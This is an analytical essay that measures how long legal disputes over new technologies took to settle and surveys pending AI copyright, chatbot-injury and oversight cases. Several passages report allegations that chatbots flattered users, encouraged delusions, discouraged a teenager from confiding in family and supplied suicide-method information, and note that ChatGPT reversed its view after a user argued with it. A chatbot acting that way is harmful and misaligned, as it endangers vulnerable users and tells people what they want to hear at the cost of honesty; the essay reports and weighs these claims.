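| Liability of carmakers | 1908 (Model T); late 1920s (half of households) | By 1911 (Olds Motor Works v. Shaffer, Kentucky) | 1911 (Kentucky); 1916 (New York) | 1916 (MacPherson), in New York; up to 1966 in slower states | 1963 (Greenman), partly reversed from the 1980s |
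| Federal safety oversight | Cars: 1908; aircraft: mid-1930s | None decisive | None decisive | Cars: 1966 (motor vehicle safety act); aircraft: 1926 (Air Commerce Act) | None of the basic rule |

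## The timelines compared

Of the six disputes over copying, patents and speech, those over internet intermediaries, file sharing and video recorders each had a settled main rule within ten years of mass adoption. Photocopying took 35 years and software patents 45, while sampling is still unsettled after 39. The last five rows of the table cover the injury and safety questions raised by railways, cars and aircraft.

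| Dispute | Mass adoption | First major lawsuit | First binding appeals ruling | Settling event | Lag in years | Reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet intermediaries | About 1995 | 1990 | 1997 | 1998 | 3 | 2018, 2024 |
| File sharing | 1999 | 1999 | 2001 | 2005 | 6 | 2026 |
| Video recorders | 1975 (first sale) | 1976 | 1981 | 1984 | 9 | None |
| Photocopying | 1959 | 1968 | 1994 | 1994 | 35 | None |
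| Software patents | About 1969 | By 1971 | 1971 | 2014 | 45 | 2010 |
| Music sampling | About 1987 | 1991 | 2003 | None yet | At least 39 | Never settled |
| Aircraft safety rules | Mid-1930s | None decisive | None decisive | 1926 | 0 (rules came first) | None |
| Carmakers' liability | 1908 | By 1911 | 1911 | 1916 (New York) | 8 | 1963 |
| Railway liability | About 1850 | No single case | No single case | About 1870 | 20 | 1911, for workers |
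| Railway safety rules | About 1850 | None decisive | None decisive | 1893 | 43 | None |
| Car safety rules | 1908 | None decisive | None decisive | 1966 | 58 | None |

In the table, the software patent dispute reopens before it is settled because a 1998 ruling had seemed to end it. The railway liability dates are the roughest.

### The survival curve

Sampling is the only one of the six disputes still open, so a plain average cannot account for it. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they use a survival curve to deal with it. For disputes, the curve shows the share still open after each number of years.

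The share of disputes still open starts at 100%. Each time a dispute settles, the calculation multiplies that share by the fraction of disputes still under observation that stayed open. A censored dispute counts as under observation until its last known year and then drops out without lowering the share.

| Years since mass adoption | Event | Disputes under observation | Share still open afterwards |
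|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Internet intermediaries settle | 6 | 100% × 5/6 = 83% |
| 6 | File sharing settles | 5 | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 9 | Video recorders settle | 4 | 67% × 3/4 = 50% |
| 35 | Photocopying settles | 3 | 50% × 2/3 = 33% |
| 39 | Sampling drops out, still open | 2 | 33% |
| 45 | Software patents settle | 1 | 33% × 0/1 = 0% |

The curve falls to zero at 45 years only because software patents were the last dispute still under observation, and that dispute ended then. Sampling may well stay in dispute for longer than 45 years.

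Three of the six disputes closed within nine years, and the other three took at least 35. These figures are more informative than the median, the time by which half the disputes had closed, because any number from 9 to 35 years would qualify. The midpoint of that range is 22 years, and none of the disputes took about that long.

Six cases are very few. If they were a random sample of serious legal fights, the 95% confidence interval for the share still open after nine years would be about 12% to 88%.

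The six technologies are not a random sample either. The US Supreme Court took up disputes over five of them, and cases take years to reach it. The six are also linked, because the 1984 video recorder ruling shaped the argument over file sharing. Adding six technologies that caused little legal trouble, such as the compact disc, and counting each lag as zero would lower the median to between zero and three years.

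Adding the five injury and safety questions changes the early part of the curve very little.

| Years since mass adoption | Share open, six disputes | Share open, all eleven |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 82% |
| 10 | 50% | 55% |
| 20 | 50% | 45% |
| 30 | 50% | 45% |
| 40 | 33% | 36% |
| 50 | 0% | 12% |

The median of the eleven lags is 20 years, but that figure comes from railway liability, the least certain entry, and the nearest lags on either side are 9 and 35 years. The two counts agree more closely at ten years, when about half of the disputes are still open on each. Among the added cases, the two liability questions took 8 and 20 years, while the three sets of safety rules took 0, 43 and 58. The safety rules varied more because their timing depended on when Congress chose to act.

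### How far the dates can move

Several start and end dates are judgement calls, so the next table recalculates the lags using other reasonable choices. The shortest estimate runs from wide use, instead of first sale, to the earliest event that could count as an ending, such as the 1976 Copyright Act for photocopying or routine licensing for sampling. The longest estimate treats a reopened dispute as a continuation of the original and counts software patents as still unsettled.

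| Dispute | Shortest reading | Main reading | Longest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet intermediaries | 2 | 3 | At least 31 |
| File sharing | 5 | 6 | 27 |
| Video recorders | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Photocopying | 14 | 35 | 35 |
| Music sampling | 6 | At least 39 | At least 39 |
| Software patents | 33 | 45 | At least 57 |
| Median | 5 to 6 | 9 to 35 | 35 |

The median time to settle a dispute is about six times as long on the longest reading of "settled" as on the shortest, though the law is the same in both. The shortest reading roughly marks when a business could plan its costs, which companies usually care about more. The longest is closer to when a lawyer could state a rule that would not change again. The gap between the two is widest for sampling.

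Measuring from the first major lawsuit avoids the argument over when mass adoption occurred. By this measure, file sharing took six years, video recorders and internet intermediaries eight each, photocopying 26 and software patents 43, while sampling has taken at least 35. The three shortest disputes are now close together, at six to eight years, which is roughly how long one contested case takes. The Betamax suit took about three years to reach a trial ruling, two more in the appeals court, and a little over two in the Supreme Court. *Grokster* was quicker, at under four years from complaint to final ruling, but it came after the Napster litigation.

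### Published estimates

Two groups of authors have measured similar waits with other cases and other dates.

| Technology or case | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 1901 | 1971 | 70 |
| Radio | 1924 | 1995 | 71 |
| Home taping | 1966 | 1984 | 18 |
| Digital music files | 1999 | 2011 | 12 |
| On-demand streaming | 2001 | 2018 | 17 |
| User-uploaded content | 2005 | 2013 | 8 |
| Smartphone patent suits | 2007 | 2018 | 11 |
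| *Google v. Oracle* | 2010 | 2021 | 11 |

The first six rows are from Rosenblatt and Singer and have a median of 17.5 years. Rosenblatt's shorter survey for the Copyright Clearance Center adds photocopying at 36 years, which raises the median to 18. The figures from these two surveys fill the gap between 9 and 35 years in the six-dispute curve, so that gap is probably due partly to which cases the curve happens to include.

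Their figure for digital files is twice the six years from Napster to *Grokster* because they count to a later event, the 2011 ruling on MP3tunes. That service let people store their own music on its servers and play it on other devices. A trial judge held that this feature qualified for the safe harbour, which in practice let Amazon and Google offer the same service without a licence. The ruling addressed a different question from *Grokster*, which concerned whether a company is liable when strangers copy from each other.

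The last two rows come from *Tracking The Slow Movement Of AI Copyright Cases* (Davies and Naydonov, 2024). The article, by two lawyers at White & Case, supports a forecast that AI copyright law will take until 2033 to settle. Davies discloses that he represented Oracle and worked on several of the smartphone cases.

The smartphone suits were a long series of patent cases among Apple, Samsung, Qualcomm, Motorola, Microsoft and other companies. The 11-year figure runs from the iPhone's launch in June 2007 to 2018, when most of the cases were over. Apple and Samsung had been suing each other since 2011, at one stage on four continents, and settled out of court in June 2018 on undisclosed terms, according to Insurance Journal's *Apple, Samsung Finally Settle Long-Running Patent Dispute* (2018). By then the main California case had 3,956 docket entries (filings and orders) in the trial court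 alone, according to the Practising Law Institute's *Apple, Samsung Settle Patent Litigation*. The last big fight ended ten months later, when Apple (2019) announced that it would pay Qualcomm and take a six-year licence, so a figure of 12 years would be equally reasonable.

Both figures measure how long the companies fought. One dispute reached the Supreme Court in 2016, but no ruling or statute ended the series. The series counts as settled only if the licences the companies signed amount to a stable practice.

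*Google v. Oracle* did end with a ruling, after 11 years. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of Java code without a licence so that programmers who knew the language could write for its Android phones. The appeals court held that copyright protected the lines and overturned a jury's finding of fair use, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc* (2021). In April 2021, after two trials, two appeals and two requests for Supreme Court review, the Court ruled for Google by six votes to two. Ochoa, in *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Fair Use in Google-Oracle Software Battle*, points out that the justices only assumed, for the sake of argument, that the code was copyrightable. Other software companies therefore still had no answer on whether such code can be copyrighted, the question that had started the case.

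The two timelines also start at different points, one when a product goes on sale and the other when a complaint is filed. Android phones went on sale in 2008, so counting from the product's release would give *Google v. Oracle* 13 years.

Davies and Naydonov think AI copyright resembles the smartphone lawsuits more than *Google v. Oracle*, because both involve many companies, many courts and several distinct questions. The comparison is reasonable, but the ChatGPT conversation they include in their evidence has no value as support. ChatGPT first called the analogy partial, then said it was convinced after one of them argued the point.

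### Is the wait getting shorter?

Rosenblatt and Singer conclude that the lag has generally shrunk over the past century, to a minimum of about eight years. They warn against drawing conclusions from so few data points but call the pattern rough but clear.

Some of the pattern could arise because recent technologies have not had time to show long lags. A fair check is whether each technology's dispute closed within 21 years, the time YouTube has had. The disputes over the four later technologies did, but those over records and radio took longer, so the limited time available does not alone explain the result. The claim has two weaker points.

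The length of a timeline depends partly on which legal question it measures. The 70 and 71 years are how long record labels waited for rights in their recordings. Composers got answers about the same two technologies sooner. They waited eight years over records. In 1925, a year after the first national radio network, a federal appeals court held that broadcasting a song is a public performance, even though the audience is not gathered in one place. Measured by the composers' claims, the law moved as fast in the early twentieth century as in the early twenty-first. The car timeline supports this too, since New York settled the carmaker's basic duty in eight years, the same as the YouTube figure.

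The other is the end dates of the recent cases. The eight-year count for user-uploaded content ends with a trial judge's ruling that bound no other court. The same authors note that in Europe the wait was 14 years if it ended with the 2019 copyright directive, or 19 if it ended when the last member state put the directive into national law. For digital files, a footnote on file sharing in their article cites only the 2024 appeals court ruling in *Cox*, although the article appeared after the Supreme Court decided the case. If *Cox* is the last significant legal event for file sharing, the wait was 27 years, longer than for home taping.

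Music sampling also falls outside their study, which covers ways of distributing music, not making it. The sampling dispute dates from 1987 and is still open after 39 years, so including it in the middle of their series would break the trend. The six main disputes still show some sign of shorter lags over time, since the two most recent technologies, file sharing and the consumer internet, had the shortest. The rules for both were later reopened. The evidence supports the modest claim that courts and Congress now produce a first answer sooner than they often did before 1980, but it does not show that the answers last.

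### Why some disputes end quickly

The fastest answer came after a 1995 ruling penalised Prodigy for moderating its message boards, a conflict that Congress found hard to ignore. The split over sampling has not prompted a similar response, because a record company can avoid the problem by buying a licence.

The dispute over licensing songs for on-demand streaming took 17 years to settle, but the serious fight took up only the last few, after the money at stake had grown. A service such as Spotify needed a licence for every recording and a separate one for every song, and by the late 2010s tens of thousands of new tracks were arriving each day. Nobody had a complete list of who owned which song, so many songwriters went unpaid. A 2006 bill would have created a single blanket licence, but the factions could not agree on the details, and little money was at stake while streaming was small. By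 the mid-2010s streaming was becoming the industry's main source of income, and songwriters and publishers sued. Spotify and the publishers' trade association made a deal in 2016, but several publishers refused to join and kept suing. The Music Modernization Act of 2018 created a blanket licence and a nonprofit body, paid for by the services, to pass on the royalties.

Disputes also move faster, at least in court, when the parties are concentrated, which is partly why the record labels sued so much sooner than accident victims did. Davies and Naydonov similarly argue that *Google v. Oracle* moved relatively fast because it had two parties, one trial court and one appeals court. The other cases only partly support this. Dozens of film and music companies sued Grokster and had a Supreme Court ruling in less than four years, while Google and Oracle took 11 years over Java. In photocopying, one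 publisher sued one defendant, and the case ended after seven years with no rule that bound anyone else. Disputes seem to move faster when the people with the complaint act together in a court whose rulings apply nationwide.

An industry concentrated in a few states can be at a disadvantage in Congress. The American music business is based mainly in New York, Tennessee, California and Florida, while small and medium-sized companies across the country own most of its roughly 15,000 radio stations. When a bill sets labels against broadcasters, many more members of Congress hear from local broadcasters than from local labels. Rosenblatt and Singer give this as the reason American AM and FM stations still pay labels and performers nothing. The labels got their 1971 copyright only through a compromise that gave them control over copying but not over airplay.

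A workable licence can help settle the law or keep a question open. Licensing helped to settle the law on photocopying because it gave the appeals court a reason to require payment. It has kept the sampling question open because few companies bother to appeal when they can buy a licence instead. The major labels also did not test YouTube's liability in court at first. Warner Music agreed in 2006 to share the advertising revenue from users' videos that contained its songs, and other owners made similar deals. Viacom, which is not a record company, brought the case instead.

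Some disputes end because the technology stops mattering. Rosenblatt and Singer put this first among their reasons for the shrinking lag. Labels lost interest in downloads once streaming arrived, as they had in home taping after the compact disc. Between 2011 and 2016, streaming revenue grew more than fivefold while download revenue fell by almost half. The industries' last big legislative push against online piracy had failed in 2012. Rosenblatt and Singer add that copyright owners have shifted their attention from platforms to AI since ChatGPT's release. If they are right, the lag has shrunk partly because owners abandoned some disputes, which can be reopened later.

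Repeated settlements have a similar result. Apple and Samsung's seven years of litigation produced one Supreme Court ruling and ended in a confidential settlement. The Viacom and Texaco cases settled before a higher court could rule. Each settlement made sense for the companies that signed it, but the next company had to argue the same question again.

Delay can also make a dispute harder to settle. Depoorter argues in *Technology and uncertainty* that slow and unclear law encourages hostility to copyright among users and pushes owners towards self-help. File sharing fits this account well, since tens of millions of people were used to getting music free by the time *Grokster* closed. Kolacz and Quintavalla, who compared legal responses to money, windmills and data storage over several centuries, suggest that social changes may matter more to regulators than technical ones. In car safety,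 for example, a book and a corporate spying scandal had changed what voters would put up with by 1966, though cars were not suddenly more dangerous than in 1956.

Eleven cases can't show how much each of these causes matters, because nearly every cause has a counterexample and several usually operate at once. The most consistent difference is that in the quick disputes someone with money needed the question settled, whereas in the slow ones most parties could tolerate the uncertainty.

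### How long settled rules last

Of the six main disputes, five reached a rule that lawyers treated as settled, and three of those rules later changed. The 1998 ruling that opened the way to software and business-method patents lasted 12 years. The rule protecting websites from liability for users' speech lasted 21 years, until Congress made a narrow change to it in 2018. The file-sharing rule also lasted 21 years, until *Cox*. The photocopying rule has stood for 32 years and the video recorder rule for 42.

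The survival method can also estimate how long rules last. If the 2014 software ruling is counted as a sixth rule that has lasted 12 years so far, the share of rules still intact is 83% after 12 years and 42% after 21. A settled rule has therefore had roughly an even chance of lasting two decades. Outside these six, New York's 1916 rule on carmakers lasted 47 years before strict liability overtook it, and the 1908 piano-roll decision lasted one year.

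Settled copyright questions have been reopened since the earliest copyright statutes. Britain's first, the Statute of Anne, gave authors a fourteen-year term. An English court held that authors also had a common-law right that outlasted the term, but the House of Lords in effect reversed that ruling five years later. According to *Happy Birthday Statute of Anne* (2010), this was the first time in the modern world that a lawmaking body overruled judges' reading of a copyright statute.

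Lawyers disagree about whether *Cox* reopened anything. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), Justice Thomas presented the result as an application of the 1984 and 2005 decisions, so on his view the law had not changed. The law firm Morgan Lewis partly agrees, writing in *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) that *Grokster* left courts confused about whether inducement was a separate ground of liability or one form of an older one, and that *Cox* finally answered the question. But it also writes that the ruling "upends decades of lower court jurisprudence", which is reason enough to count it as a reopening.

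The same lawyers describe the 1984, 2005 and 2026 rulings as issued "a generation apart", and the gaps are 21 years each. The first two answered questions about new products, while the third concerned ordinary internet access, which had been in wide use for two decades. That fits the argument of Yelderman (2023), who objects to the common view that technology keeps copyright law unsettled. He finds a separate cause in the judicial process, including how the Supreme Court selects its cases. If he is right, a rule can become unsettled long after the technology behind it has stopped changing.

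## Where AI liability disputes stand

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, and tens of millions of people were using it within months. Generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request) entered its fifth year at the end of November 2026, counting from that launch. Of the six disputes over copying, patents and speech, only the one over internet intermediaries had a settled rule at that age. AI has at least two large disputes of its own. Copyright owners object that companies trained models on their work without permission, and families and state governments blame chatbots for deaths and other injuries.

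### An appeals ruling about a search engine

The first appeals ruling on AI training came from a case filed in May 2020, before ChatGPT was released. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued a start-up called Ross Intelligence. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. Ross trained a search engine on thousands of them to find the right opinions for lawyers' questions. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*, Thomson Reuters had refused Ross a licence, and Ross used another company, LegalEase, to get around this. Ross closed its service in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit.

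Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting temporarily as a trial judge, changed his mind during the case. In September 2023 he left originality and fair use to a jury. He postponed the trial two days before it was due to start, and in February 2025 he ruled for Thomson Reuters himself. He found at least 2,243 of the copied headnotes original enough for copyright and held that Ross's copying was not fair use.

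The Third Circuit upheld the ruling against Ross on 29 September 2026 in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote, "In truth, this is no more than an ordinary copyright case." Ross's defence failed because the company had hoped to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

Ross's search engine found existing opinions and wrote nothing new, so the decision leaves generative AI companies room to argue that their cases are different. The judges emphasised this, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, though copyright lawyers expect other plaintiffs to test the reasoning almost at once. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance,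 which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance, a writers' group that favours broad fair use, objects in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, under which nobody can own a form of words if there are only a few ways to express the idea behind it.

The ruling probably helps newspapers more than novelists. Someone who asks a chatbot about yesterday's news may not visit the newspaper's site, which is close to what Thomson Reuters feared from Ross. A chatbot that learned grammar and plot from a novel less obviously replaces it.

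Ross asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on 2 December 2026, and Ross will ask the Supreme Court to take the case, according to Faisal's *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (2026).

Ross has 90 days from the refusal, until about 2 March 2027, to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, and can request up to 60 more. The justices normally fill their calendar for a term by January, so they could not realistically hear the case before the term that opens in October 2027, and would then decide it by the summer of 2028. They may well decline, because no other appeals court has disagreed with the Third Circuit, the product is defunct, and the case is still open in the trial court, where Bibas granted only partial judgment.

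### Two California judges in one week

In June 2025, two federal trial judges in San Francisco ruled on generative AI within days of each other. Both found for the AI company on training, but their reasons are hard to reconcile.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training the Claude models on books and scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought were both fair use. He held that the copies Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites were not fair use, regardless of what it later did with them, because the company had kept them as a permanent library.

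Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta* two days later. He found Meta's use of thirteen authors' books highly transformative, meaning it served a new purpose, and held that the authors could win only with strong evidence of harm to their market. They had almost none, so he ruled for Meta (PayAuthors, *Kadrey v. Meta*, 2026). But he thought training without permission would be illegal in many other cases. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises the holding as "usually not fair use, but due to poor lawyering, fair use found".

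The judges disagreed about which kind of harm counts. Chhabria thought a model could flood the market with cheap books that copy no particular author but still reduce every author's sales, which lawyers now call "market dilution". Alsup had dismissed the same worry by comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces more competing writers. Chhabria answered that no schoolchild can produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time. His economic argument is stronger, but no appeals court has decided whether, in AI cases, the fourth fair-use factor covers competition from works that copy nothing.

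Neither ruling has reached an appeals court on that question. Anthropic faced a trial over the pirated library, with a class covering roughly 480,000 books. Damages could have exceeded $70 billion at the legal maximum for wilful infringement. The company instead agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and a judge gave the deal final approval in July 2026 (Williams 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). The only remaining dispute is over legal fees. Two law firms left out of the fee award have appealed to the Ninth Circuit (Law360, *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*), but their appeal cannot produce a ruling on fair use.

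The thirteen authors asked Chhabria in June 2026 for permission to appeal early. They argued that the question was new and judges had already disagreed on it, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. By the end of July there was no early appeal, and Contreras listed a trial on other issues as scheduled. Unless that changed afterwards, the authors have to wait until the whole case ends to appeal.

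### Fifty-six briefs in New York

The case most likely to produce a general rule is in Manhattan. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 the federal courts combined a dozen such suits before one judge, Sidney Stein. Both sides asked him in September 2026 to rule without a trial (Hendrix 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The book authors want to sue as a class, but Stein has not yet certified one.

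OpenAI argues that its models learn from the plaintiffs' works without reproducing them. The plaintiffs reply that OpenAI made unlicensed copies, some from pirate sites, to build a competing product. They also claim that ChatGPT's answers can infringe copyright, so a ruling on training would not necessarily end the case.

Judge Stein accepted 56 briefs from people and groups that are not parties to the case. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for OpenAI and Microsoft, and 8 for neither. The total is probably a record for a copyright case at the trial stage. The US Justice Department had already urged Stein on 4 September to find that training is fair use.

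At least 44 of the briefs discuss market dilution. The publishers' trade association warns that publishers could lose revenue to a flood of AI-generated books. Authors Alliance calls this "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that if readers buy AI-assisted romances instead of *Bridgerton*, copyright law gives its author no right to keep those books off the market. Authors Alliance adds that a legal rule also applies to technologies other than the one that prompted it. This is the best reason for caution, because a dilution rule could later be used against any cheap way of producing books.

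Plaintiffs also need evidence to prove market dilution. In October Stein struck out a study suggesting that AI books were displacing human ones. OpenAI had complained that the study's author failed to disclose a conflict of interest over funding, which the author denies, and the plaintiffs did not oppose OpenAI's request to strike the study, according to Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus*. Chhabria had ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs lacked this kind of evidence.

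The other argument about harm comes from a photocopying case, *Texaco*. The New York appeals court's 1994 ruling in that case, which Stein has to follow, let judges count lost licence fees where a market for licences exists or is likely to develop. The Copyright Clearance Center, whose licence *Texaco* helped to establish, has joined the publishers' brief to argue that licensing is practical and commercially reasonable. The two California judges refused to count such fees. The New York appeals court held in 2006 that owners cannot claim them when the copying is transformative, so the fee argument will probably depend on whether Stein thinks training is transformative.

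### Which appeals are pending

The last briefs were due on 6 November 2026, and Stein was to schedule oral argument after that. If he rules for OpenAI on everything, the plaintiffs can appeal at once. If he rejects fair use, OpenAI may have to go through a trial on damages before it can appeal, unless both he and the appeals court allow an early appeal. Either way, a generative AI case from New York is very unlikely to reach the Supreme Court before the term that opens in October 2028, and a later term is more likely.

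Two other cases are already on appeal. A group of programmers has taken *Doe v. GitHub* to the Ninth Circuit, and the news site Raw Story has taken its suit against OpenAI to the Second Circuit. Both mainly concern a law against removing copyright notices from works, so neither is likely to decide whether training is fair use.

Plaintiffs are still filing copyright suits against AI companies. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) showed 138 suits by 29 August 2026. Music publishers filed most of that month's new suits, according to *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from August 2026* (Kim, 2026). The map also shows settlements narrowing the older cases. One of the three big record companies has settled with the song generator Suno, and two of the three have settled with its rival Udio.

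### The Character.AI case

Injury suits over AI began later than copyright suits, just as injury suits over railways and cars came after other kinds of suits. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself that February after months of conversation with a chatbot on the company's Character.AI app. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders.

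In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She was not prepared, at that early stage, to accept the defendants' argument that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment. A trial was due in November 2026, but the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families that January, so the best-known ruling on chatbot injuries is a preliminary one by a single trial judge.

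OpenAI is now the main defendant. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, sued it that August, and seven more suits over suicides and delusions followed in November. By June 2026 more than 20 were pending (Stan 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed another four on 14 October. California has put many of these cases into a coordinated proceeding, in which one judge handles their preliminary questions, and the group expects the new ones to join it (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). California used the same procedure for the social media cases and sent a test case to a jury first.

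### Product, service or speech

An injured user can rely on strict liability if a chatbot is a product, but generally has to prove negligence if it is a service. Courts have been reluctant to extend product liability from physical objects to information. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and ate poisonous ones. The judges held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software might be one if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

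Conway made a similar distinction. She treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about the app's design, such as its lack of an age check, but not for her claims about ideas or expression in the conversations. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because a chatbot's design affects users almost entirely through what it writes. For example, a tendency to flatter people is a design choice, but users encounter it only in the chatbot's replies.

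### Whose words they are

Section 230 protects websites from liability only for information from "another" provider. The argument against protecting chatbot companies is that the model composes the sentences, so the company helps to create them. Justice Gorsuch suggested as much at the *Gonzalez* hearing in 2023, and the statute's two sponsors have said they did not mean it to cover generative AI. A company can argue that its model recombines text other people wrote, in answer to a prompt the user wrote. The protection seems much more plausible when a chatbot merely quotes a web page it has found.

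The law on Section 230 defences for chatbots is less settled than Stan suggests in reporting that courts have already rejected them. In Garcia's case, the company relied on free speech and did not raise Section 230, and only an appeals court's decision on the point would bind other judges.

### Proving that the chatbot caused the harm

A plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without a fault in the chatbot, and that the link between them is close enough to count legally. The second part is difficult to show in suicide cases because judges traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which broke the chain between an earlier wrong and the death. They made exceptions when the wrong had left someone unable to control their actions, or when the defendant, such as a hospital, had a duty to protect them.

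Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods. OpenAI replied that he had misused the service and got around its safeguards, that he had shown signs of risk for years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts draw on the same chat logs. Most injury cases have no such record, so chatbot cases should be easier to prove than, say, harm from a social media feed. But the logs cannot show what a troubled teenager would have done without the chatbot. People in distress may also use chatbots more, so counting deaths among heavy users would not establish causation either.

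### Nine states against OpenAI

The states have chosen claims that avoid much of this. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. It argues that ChatGPT is dangerous and played a part in mass shootings and users' suicides, according to Stan. Its attorney general also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. On 14 October eight more states sued: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. These eight share outside lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical. Each sued in its own courts, so judges in nine states will consider many of the same claims at the same time.

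The eight suits mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe. They cite dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and failures to discourage violence or suicide. The states also object to the company's collection of children's data and to flattering, humanlike replies, which they think the company designed to make users dependent. Iowa has added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

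A state that sues over misleading claims can usually seek penalties without proving that the product killed a particular person. It also need not show that a chatbot is a product. Section 230 gives OpenAI little protection because the statements at issue are the company's own. But a verdict on advertising would give families little guidance on who pays for an injury. The states' suit against Meta settled soon after its trial began, and the nine suits could end the same way.

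### A directive in Europe and a bill in Congress

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs the program or uses it over the internet. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It also allows compensation for medically recognised psychological harm, which matters for users who developed delusions.

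The directive also makes proof easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption. The directive's preamble excludes information as such, so a company could still argue that a harmful answer is information, much as the mushroom book's publisher did.

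The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have covered claims based on fault, including some that product liability does not reach, such as discrimination by a hiring system. It too would have let courts presume a causal link. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so those claims remain under the national laws of the 27 member states.

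In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue under a single national standard. Like the patent bill, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

### The dates so far

Both disputes are still unsettled, so the lag for each will be at least four years. The copyright dispute is further along only if *Ross* counts as part of it. Its main question, whether a company may train a generative model on other people's work, still has no binding answer anywhere in the country.

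| Dispute | Mass adoption | First major lawsuit | First binding appeals ruling | Settling event | Reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on copyrighted work | November 2022 | 2020 (Ross); 2023 for chatbots | 2026 (Ross, Third Circuit), not on generative AI | None yet | Nothing settled to reopen |
| Injury from chatbots | November 2022 | 2024 (Garcia v. Character Technologies) | None known | None yet in the US; EU product rules apply from December 2026 | Nothing settled to reopen |

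## Where AI oversight rules stand

An oversight rule is a duty that a company owes to a public authority whether or not it has hurt anyone. The company may have to test a system before release, report accidents, get a licence, or make sure a person can stop the system. Aircraft certification works this way, and car safety standards have since the 1960s. Europe and several American states already have such duties for AI, while the main liability questions still have no binding answer.

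Oversight rules and liability lawsuits follow different timetables. A lawsuit needs an injured person and a lawyer, and its pace then depends on the judges and the parties. Legislators set the date an oversight rule takes effect, so a company can look up when it must comply, though legislators can also change that date. A rule can even come before the product, as when the EU proposed its AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT came out.

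Four dates mark an oversight rule's progress: when it is proposed, when it is enacted, when an authority can first penalise a company for breaking it, and when an authority first enforces it. Companies usually don't have to change what they do until the third date, although enactment gets the most attention. It often isn't clear how an authority interprets the rule until the fourth.

### The EU AI Act and its postponement

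The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act bans a few uses of AI and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. During the negotiations, the EU's governments and Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. The Act became law in June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules were to apply in stages. According to *AI Act*, a European Parliament research briefing, the bans applied from February 2025 and the duties on makers of general-purpose models from August 2025. The Commission could not fine those makers until 2 August 2026.

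Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on that day too. They cover AI used in areas such as hiring, education and policing, and require the maker to design the system so that a person can understand, override or stop it. But the technical standards for meeting these duties did not exist. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law, so without standards each company would have had to guess how to meet the requirements.

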